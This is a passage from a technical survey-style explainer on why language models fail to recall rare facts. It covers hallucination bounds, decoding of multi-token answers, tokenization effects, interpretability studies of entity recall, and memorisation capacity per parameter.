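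Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Removing one of the 1,000 at random has a 20% chance of removing the only statement of that person's birthday. If a new birthday question is drawn the same way as the training statements, it should therefore also have about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the training text.

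For a new person, the model can only guess among 365 dates. Of the next 1,000 questions, about 200 would be about new people, and the model would get about 199 of those wrong. The error rate is therefore about 20%, the number of facts seen once divided by the total number of statements. If 200 people appear once and another 800 appear ten times each, there are 8,200 statements, so the predicted error rate is 2.4%, even though 20% of the people appear only once.

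The formal result subtracts several terms from this share. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \frac{S}{N} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *S* is the number of facts seen once, *N* is the number of training statements, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With *N* = 1,000, the third term alone is about 2.4, so the formula gives no useful minimum. If *S*/*N* stays at 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7% for a million statements and 18.9% for a billion. The 20% in the example is therefore an expected value, and it is close to a guaranteed minimum only for very large amounts of text.

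The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, meaning each option is equally likely to be the right answer and no other fact gives a clue to it. Birthdays fit this well, but native languages don't, because people can guess someone's native language from their name. The training text must contain no errors and state each fact in only one way, and the questions must come up as often as they do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that breaking some of these assumptions, for example by including false statements, would usually raise the error rate.

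The remaining assumption is that the model is calibrated. We can estimate δ by comparing how often the model produces statements to which it gives more than a small threshold probability with how often those statements appear in the training text. Pretraining pushes this difference towards zero, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

A model can escape the bound by abstaining, because abstaining increases this term. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a false birthday, but it gives that answer far more often than the training text does. If the phrase appears in 1% of cases in the text, δ is 0.99 and the minimum error rate falls below zero. The bound therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. Further training can reduce a model's errors by teaching it to abstain, without teaching it any more birthdays.

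In the birthday example, the errors come from people the model has never seen. The 200 people mentioned once are only used to estimate how many unseen people there are, so the theorem does not show that models forget facts they have seen only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also describes a simple method that memorises every fact in its training text and still makes errors at about this rate, so the theorem's minimum error rate could not be much higher without further assumptions.

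Real models follow this relationship only loosely. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to fit it as an exact equation, but the coefficients varied so much with the type of model, its size and the data that they used it only as a qualitative guide. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the original bound gives no useful limit for a large enough body of text without an added assumption about how probable different facts are.

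Kalai and Vempala also point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to make errors on facts that appear repeatedly, so weak storage or failed retrieval would have to explain much of the long-tail problem. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant training documents. A model with perfect memory would score far higher, even if only a third of those documents stated the fact.

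## Why are answers of several tokens harder to produce?

Models may also fail on rare facts because rare names tend to split into several tokens, which makes them harder to produce. LAMA avoided this problem by allowing only single-token answers, but that excluded many facts. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) found in *BEAR* that the tokenizer of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, splits 88% of 194 country names. With that tokenizer, LAMA would lose 63% of the facts in an average relation.

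In most tests, models score worse on answers of several tokens. Some of the gap comes from the methods researchers use to extract long answers, especially from masked models, and some comes from long answers being rarer.

### Filling several blanks

A masked model puts exactly one token in each blank. BERT needs two blanks to produce "New York", for example, so a researcher has to choose the number of blanks without knowing the answer. The predicted tokens also have to belong to the same answer.

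Suppose a model has two blanks for someone's birthplace and gives Los Angeles a probability of 35%, New York 30% and New Orleans 15%, with the other 20% spread thinly over many places. Taken separately, the most likely tokens are "New" for the first blank (45%) and "Angeles" for the second (35%). A model that fills both blanks at once therefore answers "New Angeles".

*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of filling the blanks. The independent method fills them all at once, as above. The left-to-right method fills the first blank and then predicts the next with that token in place, so after "New" it predicts "York", which now has a probability of 67%. The confidence method fills the blank whose predicted token has the highest probability, then predicts the remaining blanks again and repeats.

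In the example, both of these methods answer New York, which is a real city, but the model's most likely answer is Los Angeles. Beam search can find it by keeping several unfinished answers at each step. If it keeps both "New" and "Los", it can compare the complete names and pick Los Angeles.

To choose the number of blanks, the researchers ran each English prompt with one to five blanks, added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each version, and chose the version with the highest total. They also tried refining an answer by hiding one token at a time and predicting it again.

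### Gains on long answers, losses on short ones

X-FACTR has cloze prompts in 23 languages for facts from 46 relations. The researchers sampled more of the facts that Wikipedia mentions often. In English, 59% of the 45,684 facts have multi-token answers. The table gives a multilingual BERT's accuracy on the English facts, in percent.

| Method | Single-token answers | Multi-token answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
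| Independent | 22.4 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Left to right | 20.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| By confidence | 19.5 | 7.4 | 13.6 |
| By confidence, refined, with updated probabilities | 12.9 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| The same with beam search | 9.3 | 11.1 | 10.8 |

The last two methods recalculate the probability of every token in the answer whenever one token changes. With beam search added, this roughly doubled accuracy on multi-token answers but more than halved it on single-token ones, so the overall score fell. The better methods found correct answers that the independent method missed. For the capital of India, the independent method gave Rajasthan and the best one gave New Delhi.

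But the best method also scored some long phrases above correct short answers. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ___", the model's single-token answer was "Spanish", but the method returned "his own words". This uninformative phrase probably gets a high score because each of its three words is easy to predict when the other two are visible.

Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, which might seem to favour short answers. Jiang and colleagues tried dividing the total by the number of blanks, but overall accuracy fell from 13.7% to 8.6%, and accuracy on multi-token answers also fell.

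Telling the model how many blanks the right answer needed raised accuracy by 75% on average across languages. Choosing the length is therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it, because English accuracy was still below 20%.

In Chinese, by contrast, better methods raised overall accuracy from 2.5% to 6.8%. Almost all the Chinese answers (22,932 of 23,142) have several tokens, so errors on single-token answers had little effect on the total.

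### What the model wrote instead

Jiang and colleagues also sorted a sample of the model's predictions by type of error. The percentages below are shares of the whole sample, including correct predictions, which made up 20% in English and 12% in Greek.

| Error | English example | English | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the subject | "Malin Reuterwall plays with the Reuterwall team" | 22% | 25% |
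| Uninformative words | "Switzerland is named after him" | 18% | 27% |
| Wrong entity | "Austria maintains diplomatic relations with the United States" | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong kind of answer | "Nin9 2 5ive was written in the 1880s" (Cantonese) | 8% | 0% |
| Related concept | "Christof Lauer used to work in Germany" (Melsungen) | 7% | 2% |
| Not a word | "Randy Newman plays D.D" (piano) | 6% | 12% |

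Some of these completions are true, so they aren't failures of recall. Austria has diplomatic relations with the United States, and Melsungen is in Germany. In many other cases, the model completed the sentence fluently without naming anything, which a cloze prompt allows.

### Ranking whole answers

One way to stop a model from writing "him" is to give it a list of possible answers. In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) translated LAMA into 53 languages and had a multilingual BERT rank candidates instead of filling blanks freely. The candidates for each relation were all the objects in LAMA's facts for it, so the model chose among cities when asked for a birthplace.

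The score of a candidate is the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log p(m_i = e_i \mid t_l)$$

Here the candidate *e* consists of the tokens $e_1$ to $e_l$, $t_l$ is the prompt with *l* blanks, and $m_i$ is the token in blank *i*. For example, "Hamburg" is a single token for this model, so its prompt has one blank. The French "Hambourg" splits into "Ham" and "bourg", so its prompt has two.

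The model scores each candidate with all the blanks empty, so the probability of "bourg" doesn't depend on "Ham". The independent method has the same weakness, but the weakness does less harm here because "New Angeles" is not on the list of candidates.

Average precision on multi-token answers was 0.17 with the list and 0.03 without it. Some of the improvement must come from easier guessing, since a relation whose answers are continents has very few candidates.

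Kassner and colleagues also queried the multilingual model for each fact in every available language and took the most common answer. This raised its score on LAMA from 35.0% in English alone to 41.1%, above the 38.5% of an English-only BERT. Jiang and colleagues' results help explain the improvement. Of the facts their model recalled, it recalled half in only one language and 3% in more than five. Even English and Dutch, the pair with the most overlap, shared only 34% of their correct answers. When asked in English who develops the messaging service Tencent QQ, the model answered "QQ", but in Chinese it correctly answered Tencent.

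BEAR extends ranking to autoregressive models by scoring whole sentences. To test whether a model knows the capital of Uganda, BEAR creates one sentence for each candidate city and takes the city in the sentence with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. In the paper's example, the sentence with Kampala scores −6.2, compared with −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires.

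An autoregressive model gives a sentence's log-likelihood directly. For a masked model, BEAR hides each token in turn, has the model predict it from the rest of the sentence, and adds up the log-probabilities. When a word has several tokens, BEAR also hides the later tokens of that word, because "Ham" is easy to predict if "bourg" is visible. BEAR does this only within a word, so "York" is still visible when the model predicts "New".

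The test has 7,731 facts about fairly popular entities, and a typical question has about 23 candidate answers. Random guessing scores 4.7%, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 66.9%. Two much smaller models, similar in size to each other, scored almost the same, with 19.9% for BERT-large (masked) and 19.0% for GPT-2 Medium (autoregressive). The gap found earlier between masked and autoregressive models therefore probably had a lot to do with the format of the test.

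BEAR has models rank candidate answers instead of generating them, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose when they have to produce a long answer. A model that ranks Kampala above 22 other cities might still fail to generate "Kampala" on its own.

### How the scoring rule can change the answer

An autoregressive model writes until it stops, so it doesn't need a fixed number of blanks. But researchers still have to decide how to compare answers of different lengths, and that choice can change the result.

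Suppose the right answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.45, 0.9 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, and a wrong answer has one token with a probability of 0.40.

| Rule | Right answer (three tokens) | Wrong answer (one token) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, which compares first tokens | 0.45 | 0.40 | Right |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.34 | −0.92 | Right |
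| Total probability | 0.36 | 0.40 | Wrong |

The total is the only one of the three that measures how likely the model is to write each answer, so a model that sampled its answers would give the wrong one slightly more often than the right one. The total also has to include the chance that the model stops after the answer. If the model stops after the one-token answer only 85% of the time and otherwise extends it into a longer name, the wrong answer's total falls to 0.34. The right answer then has the higher total, provided the model always stops after it. Llama 3.1 8B extended an answer this way in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), turning "Colorado" into "Colorado River" when it was given the complete answer as the start of its response.

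Averaging log-probabilities gave the right answer in the example, but it can score a long wrong answer too high. If a wrong answer has tokens with probabilities of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.98, their product is only 0.09, but the average corresponds to about 0.45 per token, which beats a correct single-token answer at 0.40. Wiland and colleagues give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into three tokens. The last two are easy to predict after the first, so "souvenir" can get a higher average than "gift" even if the model gives "gift" a higher probability. In their tests, adding up log-probabilities generally worked better than averaging them.

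Greedy decoding can also fail when the right answer can start in several ways, because the probability is split among the possible first tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, all of which can begin an accepted name for the building. Together they had about half of the probability, but the model wrote "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because it was the most likely single token, at 0.31.

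Tokenization affects even one-letter answers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared multiple-choice accuracy when the space before the answer letter is a separate token and when it is part of the letter's token. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, this difference changed accuracy on one test by 11.7 percentage points.

### The drop from LAMA to KAMEL

In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) asked five autoregressive models questions whose answers could have any length. Given ten solved examples before each question, the best model, OPT-13b, had an F1 score of 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL.

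Longer answers may not explain the whole drop, because KAMEL differs from LAMA in many other ways. It covers 234 relations instead of 41, includes numbers such as birth years, and allows up to ten correct answers per question. On the 40 relations compared in both tests, OPT-13b scored 24.0% on KAMEL, so the extra relations explain about 6 points of the 35-point drop.

Numeric answers can't explain the other 29 points, since LAMA has none. The models did poorly on questions with several answers, partly because the solved examples often showed only one. But these questions make up only 9% of KAMEL, so they probably explain little of the 29 points.

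The other differences are harder to separate. KAMEL's answers are longer, but its entities are also more obscure, because it samples facts at random from those Wikipedia mentions. LAMA's shared vocabulary favoured countries and large cities. On the relation "shares border with", which in KAMEL is mostly about small municipalities, OPT-13b scored 0%. KAMEL also leaves out most questions whose answer appears in the subject's name.

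The paper's token counts suggest that an answer's length matters less than its obscurity. LAMA's answers are single tokens for BERT, but they average 2.87 tokens with OPT-13b's tokenizer, and KAMEL's average 4.86. OPT-13b still got more than half of LAMA right. It is far larger than BERT, so the two models can't be compared cleanly, but the result shows that a model can produce a common answer even when its tokenizer splits it.

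The 17.6% score on KAMEL also includes some answers that are easy to guess. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 9.7%. The model scored highest on animal breed (93%), because most of the animals are racehorses and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds.

### The first token is the hard one

In autoregressive models, most of the difficulty of producing a long answer seems to be in the first token. If every token were equally hard, errors would build up over the length of the answer.

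Sok and colleagues tested 16 open models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, using only questions whose answers have at least two tokens. They started each response with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. This corrected 22% to 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% for all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong, including 5.5% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Starting with a random token instead lowered accuracy by 23 points on average.

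They then supplied more tokens to see how many it took to correct each error. In 13 of the 16 models, the most common number was one, even for answers of five or more tokens. Supplying one token helped less with longer answers, presumably because it narrows them down less. For answers of five or more tokens, it raised accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

Supplying a token also gives the model information, so these figures overstate what it could do by itself. Someone told that the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the answer. To test for this, the researchers paired questions that wanted the same type of answer and swapped their first tokens, so that each token was right for one question and wrong for the other. They also matched the two tokens on the probability the model had given them beforehand. The models continued the right token more confidently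 than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%. This effect is real but modest, so many of the corrected errors may still be informed guesses.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to turn the model's state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token typically became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The researchers suggest that the first token takes more layers because the model has to settle on the whole answer before it can write the start. They analysed only correct answers, so the result doesn't explain why models get long answers wrong.

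A model can get the first token right and still give a wrong answer. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that should have answered Adam Smith but wrote Adam Levine. They found that about 24% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers started with a plausible token for the right answer. The true share may be lower, because their stricter grading by substring match may have rejected some right answers, which would have started correctly. The model scored only 33% in their setup, which drew questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Sok and colleagues, who used a grading model, measured 77% and 40% on those datasets.

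### Length or rarity?

None of these experiments compares long and short answers that are equally popular. Sok and colleagues' swapped tokens come closest, but they are matched on answer type and the model's initial probability, not popularity.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) holds popularity constant by asking the same questions with the text split into more tokens than usual. When the split was random, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 1 point for Qwen 2.5 7B, 10 for Llama 3.1 8B and 22 for OLMo 2 7B. When every character was a separate token, it fell by 4, 14 and 35 points. Extra tokens therefore hurt some models much more than others. But the experiment changes only how the model reads the question, not how it writes the answer. Models also rarely see such splits in training, so ordinary multi-token names should cause less trouble.

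Comparisons between languages have the same confound as comparisons between answers, because languages whose words split into many tokens also tend to have less training text. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy in 16 languages with the average number of tokens per word. On elementary mathematics, token counts accounted for 52% of the variation in accuracy for the 35-billion-parameter Aya 23 and 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a mathematics test doesn't measure recall.

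Controlling for an entity's popularity might not be enough to isolate the effect of answer length. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B's accuracy rises both with how often the training text mentions an entity and with how often it uses the form of the name that appears in the question. Accuracy may also depend on how often the training text uses a particular form of the answer. "USA" and "United States of America" differ in frequency as well as length, so either difference could explain why a model produces one more often than the other. A cleaner test would train two models on the same text with different tokenizers, so that the same answer is one token for one model and three for the other.

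## How does a model read a name split into tokens?

Before a model can recall anything about a person or thing, it has to read the name, and rare names are usually split into several tokens. GPT-2 reads the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which relates to sprinting.

Tokenizers split rare names more often because of how they choose tokens. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), it leaves frequent words whole and splits rare ones. Poor recall for a name like Mennea's could therefore come from the splitting, the small number of mentions, or the fact that the pieces also occur in other names. Researchers who study the computations inside trained models have worked out roughly how a model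 gets from the pieces to an answer, which helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Merging the pieces

A model keeps a long list of numbers, called a state, for each token. Each layer updates the state, first through attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and then through the feed-forward part. An autoregressive model can't use later tokens, so "nea" is the first token whose state can draw on all of Mennea's name.

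Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how models combine the pieces of a word, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They split English words that are normally single tokens into several, then compared the model's state at the last piece with its state for the whole word. They compared the states near the end of the network, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. "Folder" scored 0.94 when split into "fo" and "lder", but "food" scored only 0.51 when split into "fo" and "od".

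A poor match affects what the model predicts next. In the best-matching fifth of split words, the model predicted the same next token as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the worst-matching fifth. After "advance" and "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated "d" as the start of a new word.

To find where the merging happens, Busigin and Pinter copied parts of the computation from a word that merged well into one that merged badly, and measured how much of the gap between the two words' states this closed. When the words shared their last piece, as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" do, copying the output of the second layer's attention closed 53% of the gap. When they shared their first piece, copying that output closed only 1%, while copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention passes on which piece came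 before, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece. All 12 models tested showed the same pattern. In Llama 2 7B, even words cut into six tokens had mostly merged within about the first fifth of the network.

The experiment left out names like Mennea's, which have no single-token version to compare with. It also split names in ways the tokenizer normally would not, whereas GPT-2 receives much the same four pieces whenever Mennea's name appears. The failures therefore probably overstate the difficulty for familiar names. But a model has had little training on the pieces of a name it has seen only a few times, so a rare name can fail at this point.

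### Forgetting the pieces

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied names that the tokenizer splits. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. From the model's state at one token, the probes predicted that token, the three before it and the one after it.

At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, but it did not at other tokens. The test used only prompts that the models completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama 2 7B, so the models were losing information about a name's tokens while still recalling facts about what it named. We would expect this if a model replaces the tokens with a single representation of the whole name.

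Single-token names didn't show the effect. Their states kept information about the previous token almost perfectly. Ordinary words made of several tokens did show it, including "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Feucht and colleagues also used the effect to build a score for finding split words and names in text, but it worked poorly. With Llama 2 7B, the score found fewer than 2% of multi-token words, and about 45% of the sequences it picked out of Wikipedia were split words or names. With Llama 3 8B, only 5% were. The researchers didn't test obscure or invented names, so we can't tell from the probes whether a model merges a name it has seen only five times.

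### Adding facts to the name

The last token of a name also seems to be where a model looks up facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using 1,000 factual statements and GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" ran each prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the tokens of the name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. A third run kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value. Restoring the state at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention output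 recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject. They then edited the weights of one such layer to give the model a new fact, and in a test on another set of facts, the edited model produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. But a successful edit is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that editing weights elsewhere can also change a fact.

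Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the state at the last token of a name contains. They converted it into a ranked list of tokens, using the same step that turns a model's final state into a prediction. For the American football player Joe Montana, the list from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The figure was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J when the list came from the average of the name's token vectors before any processing.

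When Geva and colleagues switched off the feed-forward updates in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL, the share of related tokens fell by about 88%. Switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%. They therefore attribute more of this processing to the early layers than Meng and colleagues did.

At this stage, the state at "nea" in "Mennea" would gain words such as "Olympic" and "sprint". Recall can fail here for a rare name if the model learned little about the person in training, or if it combined the name's tokens badly, so that the lookup starts from a state that doesn't identify the right person.

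### Picking out the right fact

A prompt such as "Pietro Mennea competed in the sport of" puts the relation after the name, so the model has to process the name before it has any information about which fact is needed. It then has to move that one fact from "nea", the last token of the name, to "of", where it predicts the answer.

Geva and colleagues traced how information reaches the last token of the prompt by stopping that token from attending to particular earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words of the relation in earlier layers reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the name in later layers reduced it by up to 60%. The last token therefore receives information from the relation first and then from the name.

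In 68% of prompts, the final answer was the top token in what at least one attention layer added at that position. The answer's average rank in the list of tokens for the name itself was about 1,000, so attention does more than copy the most prominent fact. It also relies on the earlier lookup, because this extraction became up to 50% less common when the researchers supplied the name's state from an early layer, before the model had added most of the facts.

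Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less tidy process, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, promote facts about the subject whatever the question is. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Others promote answers that fit the relation, such as a range of countries, whoever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward layers also promote answers that fit the relation. Most of these parts can't produce the right answer alone, but the right answer scores highest because it gets support from both the subject and the relation.

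This could explain many wrong answers about rare names. If the model has stored little about the subject, the heads that read the name add little, but the heads that read the relation promote the usual countries just as strongly. The model would then give a plausible default answer, much as BERT did when researchers hid the subject.

Two limits of these experiments matter for rare and multi-token entities. First, they score only the next token, so Geva and colleagues count "Wash" as the answer when the model is about to write "Washington". Second, Chughtai and colleagues accept an answer if it is among the ten highest-scoring next tokens.

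Both groups also analysed only facts that the model got right by those standards, so their findings about well-known names can only suggest where recall fails for rare ones. Geva and colleagues' sample for GPT-2 XL also appears to be the set in which Saynova and colleagues later found many answers that seemed to rely on cues such as names. Part of the route may therefore be how the model makes a good guess, not how it recalls a fact.

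### Known and unknown names

Models also seem to encode whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got none right.

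At the last token of a name, one feature was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature, as did "20 Angry Men" and "Wilson Brown", a made-up basketball player. The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers.

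When the researchers strengthened the unknown feature in the chat version of the smaller model, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known feature, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown. The unknown feature seems to work by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which normally carries facts to the end of the prompt. Similar tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had weaker effects.

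The model could therefore fail on a rare name at this stage even if it merged the name's pieces properly and found a relevant fact. How often this happens is unclear, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded the names about which the model got exactly one fact right, and many rare entities are probably in that group.

### Giving each entity its own token

One way to avoid merging is to give each entity its own token. Heinzerling and Inui (2020) tried this for answers in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, a follow-up to the LAMA work. They trained models to memorise Wikidata facts written as sentences with the answer blanked out, and compared three ways of representing it. The table shows the best result for each in the largest test.

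| How the model gives the answer | Facts to memorise | Entities | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vocabulary entry per entity | 5 million | up to 1 million | 97% |
| The name, spelled out in tokens | 10 million | up to 6 million | 90% |
| A vector, matched to the nearest entity | 10 million | up to 6 million | 67% |

Separate vocabulary entries were the most accurate, but they made the model too slow to use with 6 million entities. Vectors stored the most facts per parameter. Spelling out the name handled all the entities without special training data, but needed an extra network to write it.

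When the models spelled out names, they failed on most of those that were both long (12 or more tokens) and rare (appearing in only one to ten facts). With vectors, name length made no difference, but rarity still mattered. Most errors involved infrequent entities, with a median of 3 occurrences, while most correct answers involved entities that occurred more than 100 times.

This is good evidence that rarity makes facts harder to memorise even when the answer isn't split into tokens. However, the vectors came from Wikidata descriptions, which may be less detailed for obscure entities, and the models still had to read the subject's name split into tokens.

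### Splitting the same question differently

*Broken Tokens?* split TriviaQA questions into more tokens than usual and did the same with WikidataQA, where models complete factual statements without a source. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from each model's chat version.

| Model | Usual tokens | Random finer split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
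| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.2 | 44.4 | 41.0 |

When the models had to read every name one letter at a time, Qwen lost 8 to 9 points, Llama 12 to 18 and OLMo 29 to 32. Qwen kept almost nine-tenths of its score and OLMo about three-fifths. The models ranked in the same order as on TriviaQA.

The losses don't measure the effect of splitting names alone, because the researchers re-split the whole prompt. Models also appear to read unusual splits as spelling mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated words cut into characters 92% of the time. But when given a misspelled word and a correct word cut into characters, it identified the misspelled one only 56% of the time, close to chance. If so, a re-split name might activate the same unknown feature as "Michael Joordan", though nobody in these studies checked this.

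Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, studied the splits that tokenizers normally produce. They asked four models 2,879 geography questions without providing sources. For Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the questions that the model got wrong contained significantly more split words than those it got right. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was reversed. The researchers claim only a correlation, which the rarity of the place names could produce even if splitting did not cause the errors.

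### Splitting, rarity or shared pieces?

All four models that Pawar and colleagues tested recalled that Helsinki is in Finland, although Phi's tokenizer splits the name into three tokens and Mistral's splits it into four. None of them recalled that the Raysko Praskalo waterfall is in Bulgaria. Both tokenizers split that name too, so splitting alone can't explain why Phi and Mistral recalled one fact and not the other. The obvious difference is that Helsinki is mentioned far more often.

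A model can also fail on a rare name that isn't split in an unusual way. "Wilson" and "Brown" are common names and probably single tokens for Gemma, yet the model treated the combination as unknown. The merging stage still has to connect the two familiar words to one person, which depends on the model having seen them together often enough.

The wrong answers about the waterfall also fit the third explanation, that pieces shared with other names mislead the model. The four models answered Slovenia, Russia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia, which all have Slavic official languages, as Bulgaria does. Qwen and Llama split the name into "Rays", "ko", "Pr", "ask" and "alo", and such pieces may have suggested the region but not the country. This is plausible because Geva and colleagues found that single tokens already carry some associations. For the most informative token in each name, 19% of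 the top 50 tokens in GPT-2 XL were related to the subject before any merging.

Rarity and shared tokens probably reinforce each other. When a model has seen a name often, it can recall facts linked to the merged name, so associations with the individual tokens matter less. For a name it has hardly seen, it may rely mostly on those associations. If so, among equally rare names of equal length, those that share tokens with famous names should get more confident wrong answers. None of these experiments made that comparison.

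## How much does model size help with rare facts?

A bigger model has more weights to store names and facts, but early studies disagreed about whether this helps with rare ones. T5's scores rose with every increase in size, while size made almost no difference on PopQA's least popular questions. Newer work suggests that both results are right. For facts of a given rarity, recall climbs from almost nothing to almost everything over a limited range of model sizes, so models that are all below or all above that range differ little.

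### How many facts fit in a parameter?

In a later paper from the same series as their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much models store by training them from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. The details were drawn at random, so a model could get them right only by storing them. Birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and gender have about 2^47.6 possible combinations, so one person's details contain about 47.6 bits of information.

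A model also gets credit for narrowing a detail down without fully learning it. If its loss on some item is *p*, it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^*p* equally likely options. The capacity ratio uses this to count the bits learned per parameter:

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of people, *P* is the number of parameters, *N*₀ is the 160 million possible names, *S*₀ is the 2^47.6 possible sets of details, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the losses on names and details. A model that had perfectly learned 10 million people would still choose among 10 million names when writing a new biography. Narrowing 160 million possible names to 10 million counts for 4 bits per person, and knowing the details counts for another 47.6, for a total of 516 million bits.

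Across models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best ratio was about 2 bits stored per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. The 516 million bits should therefore fit in roughly 260 million parameters. After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about what they had stored, with a noticeable loss only in models close to their limit.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts a founding year between 1500 and 2025 at about 9 bits, because it is one of roughly 500 possibilities. The model could therefore hold about 1.5 billion founding years, ignoring the bits needed to store the names.

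Estimates of how much a model can memorize per parameter depend on how researchers measure it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how many bits the model saved in encoding the strings. As they added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with a different family of models and random labels.

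Facts may take more space to store than random strings, because a model has to recall a fact from a name in a new sentence, but only has to continue a random string from its beginning. For recall, 2 bits is the more relevant figure.

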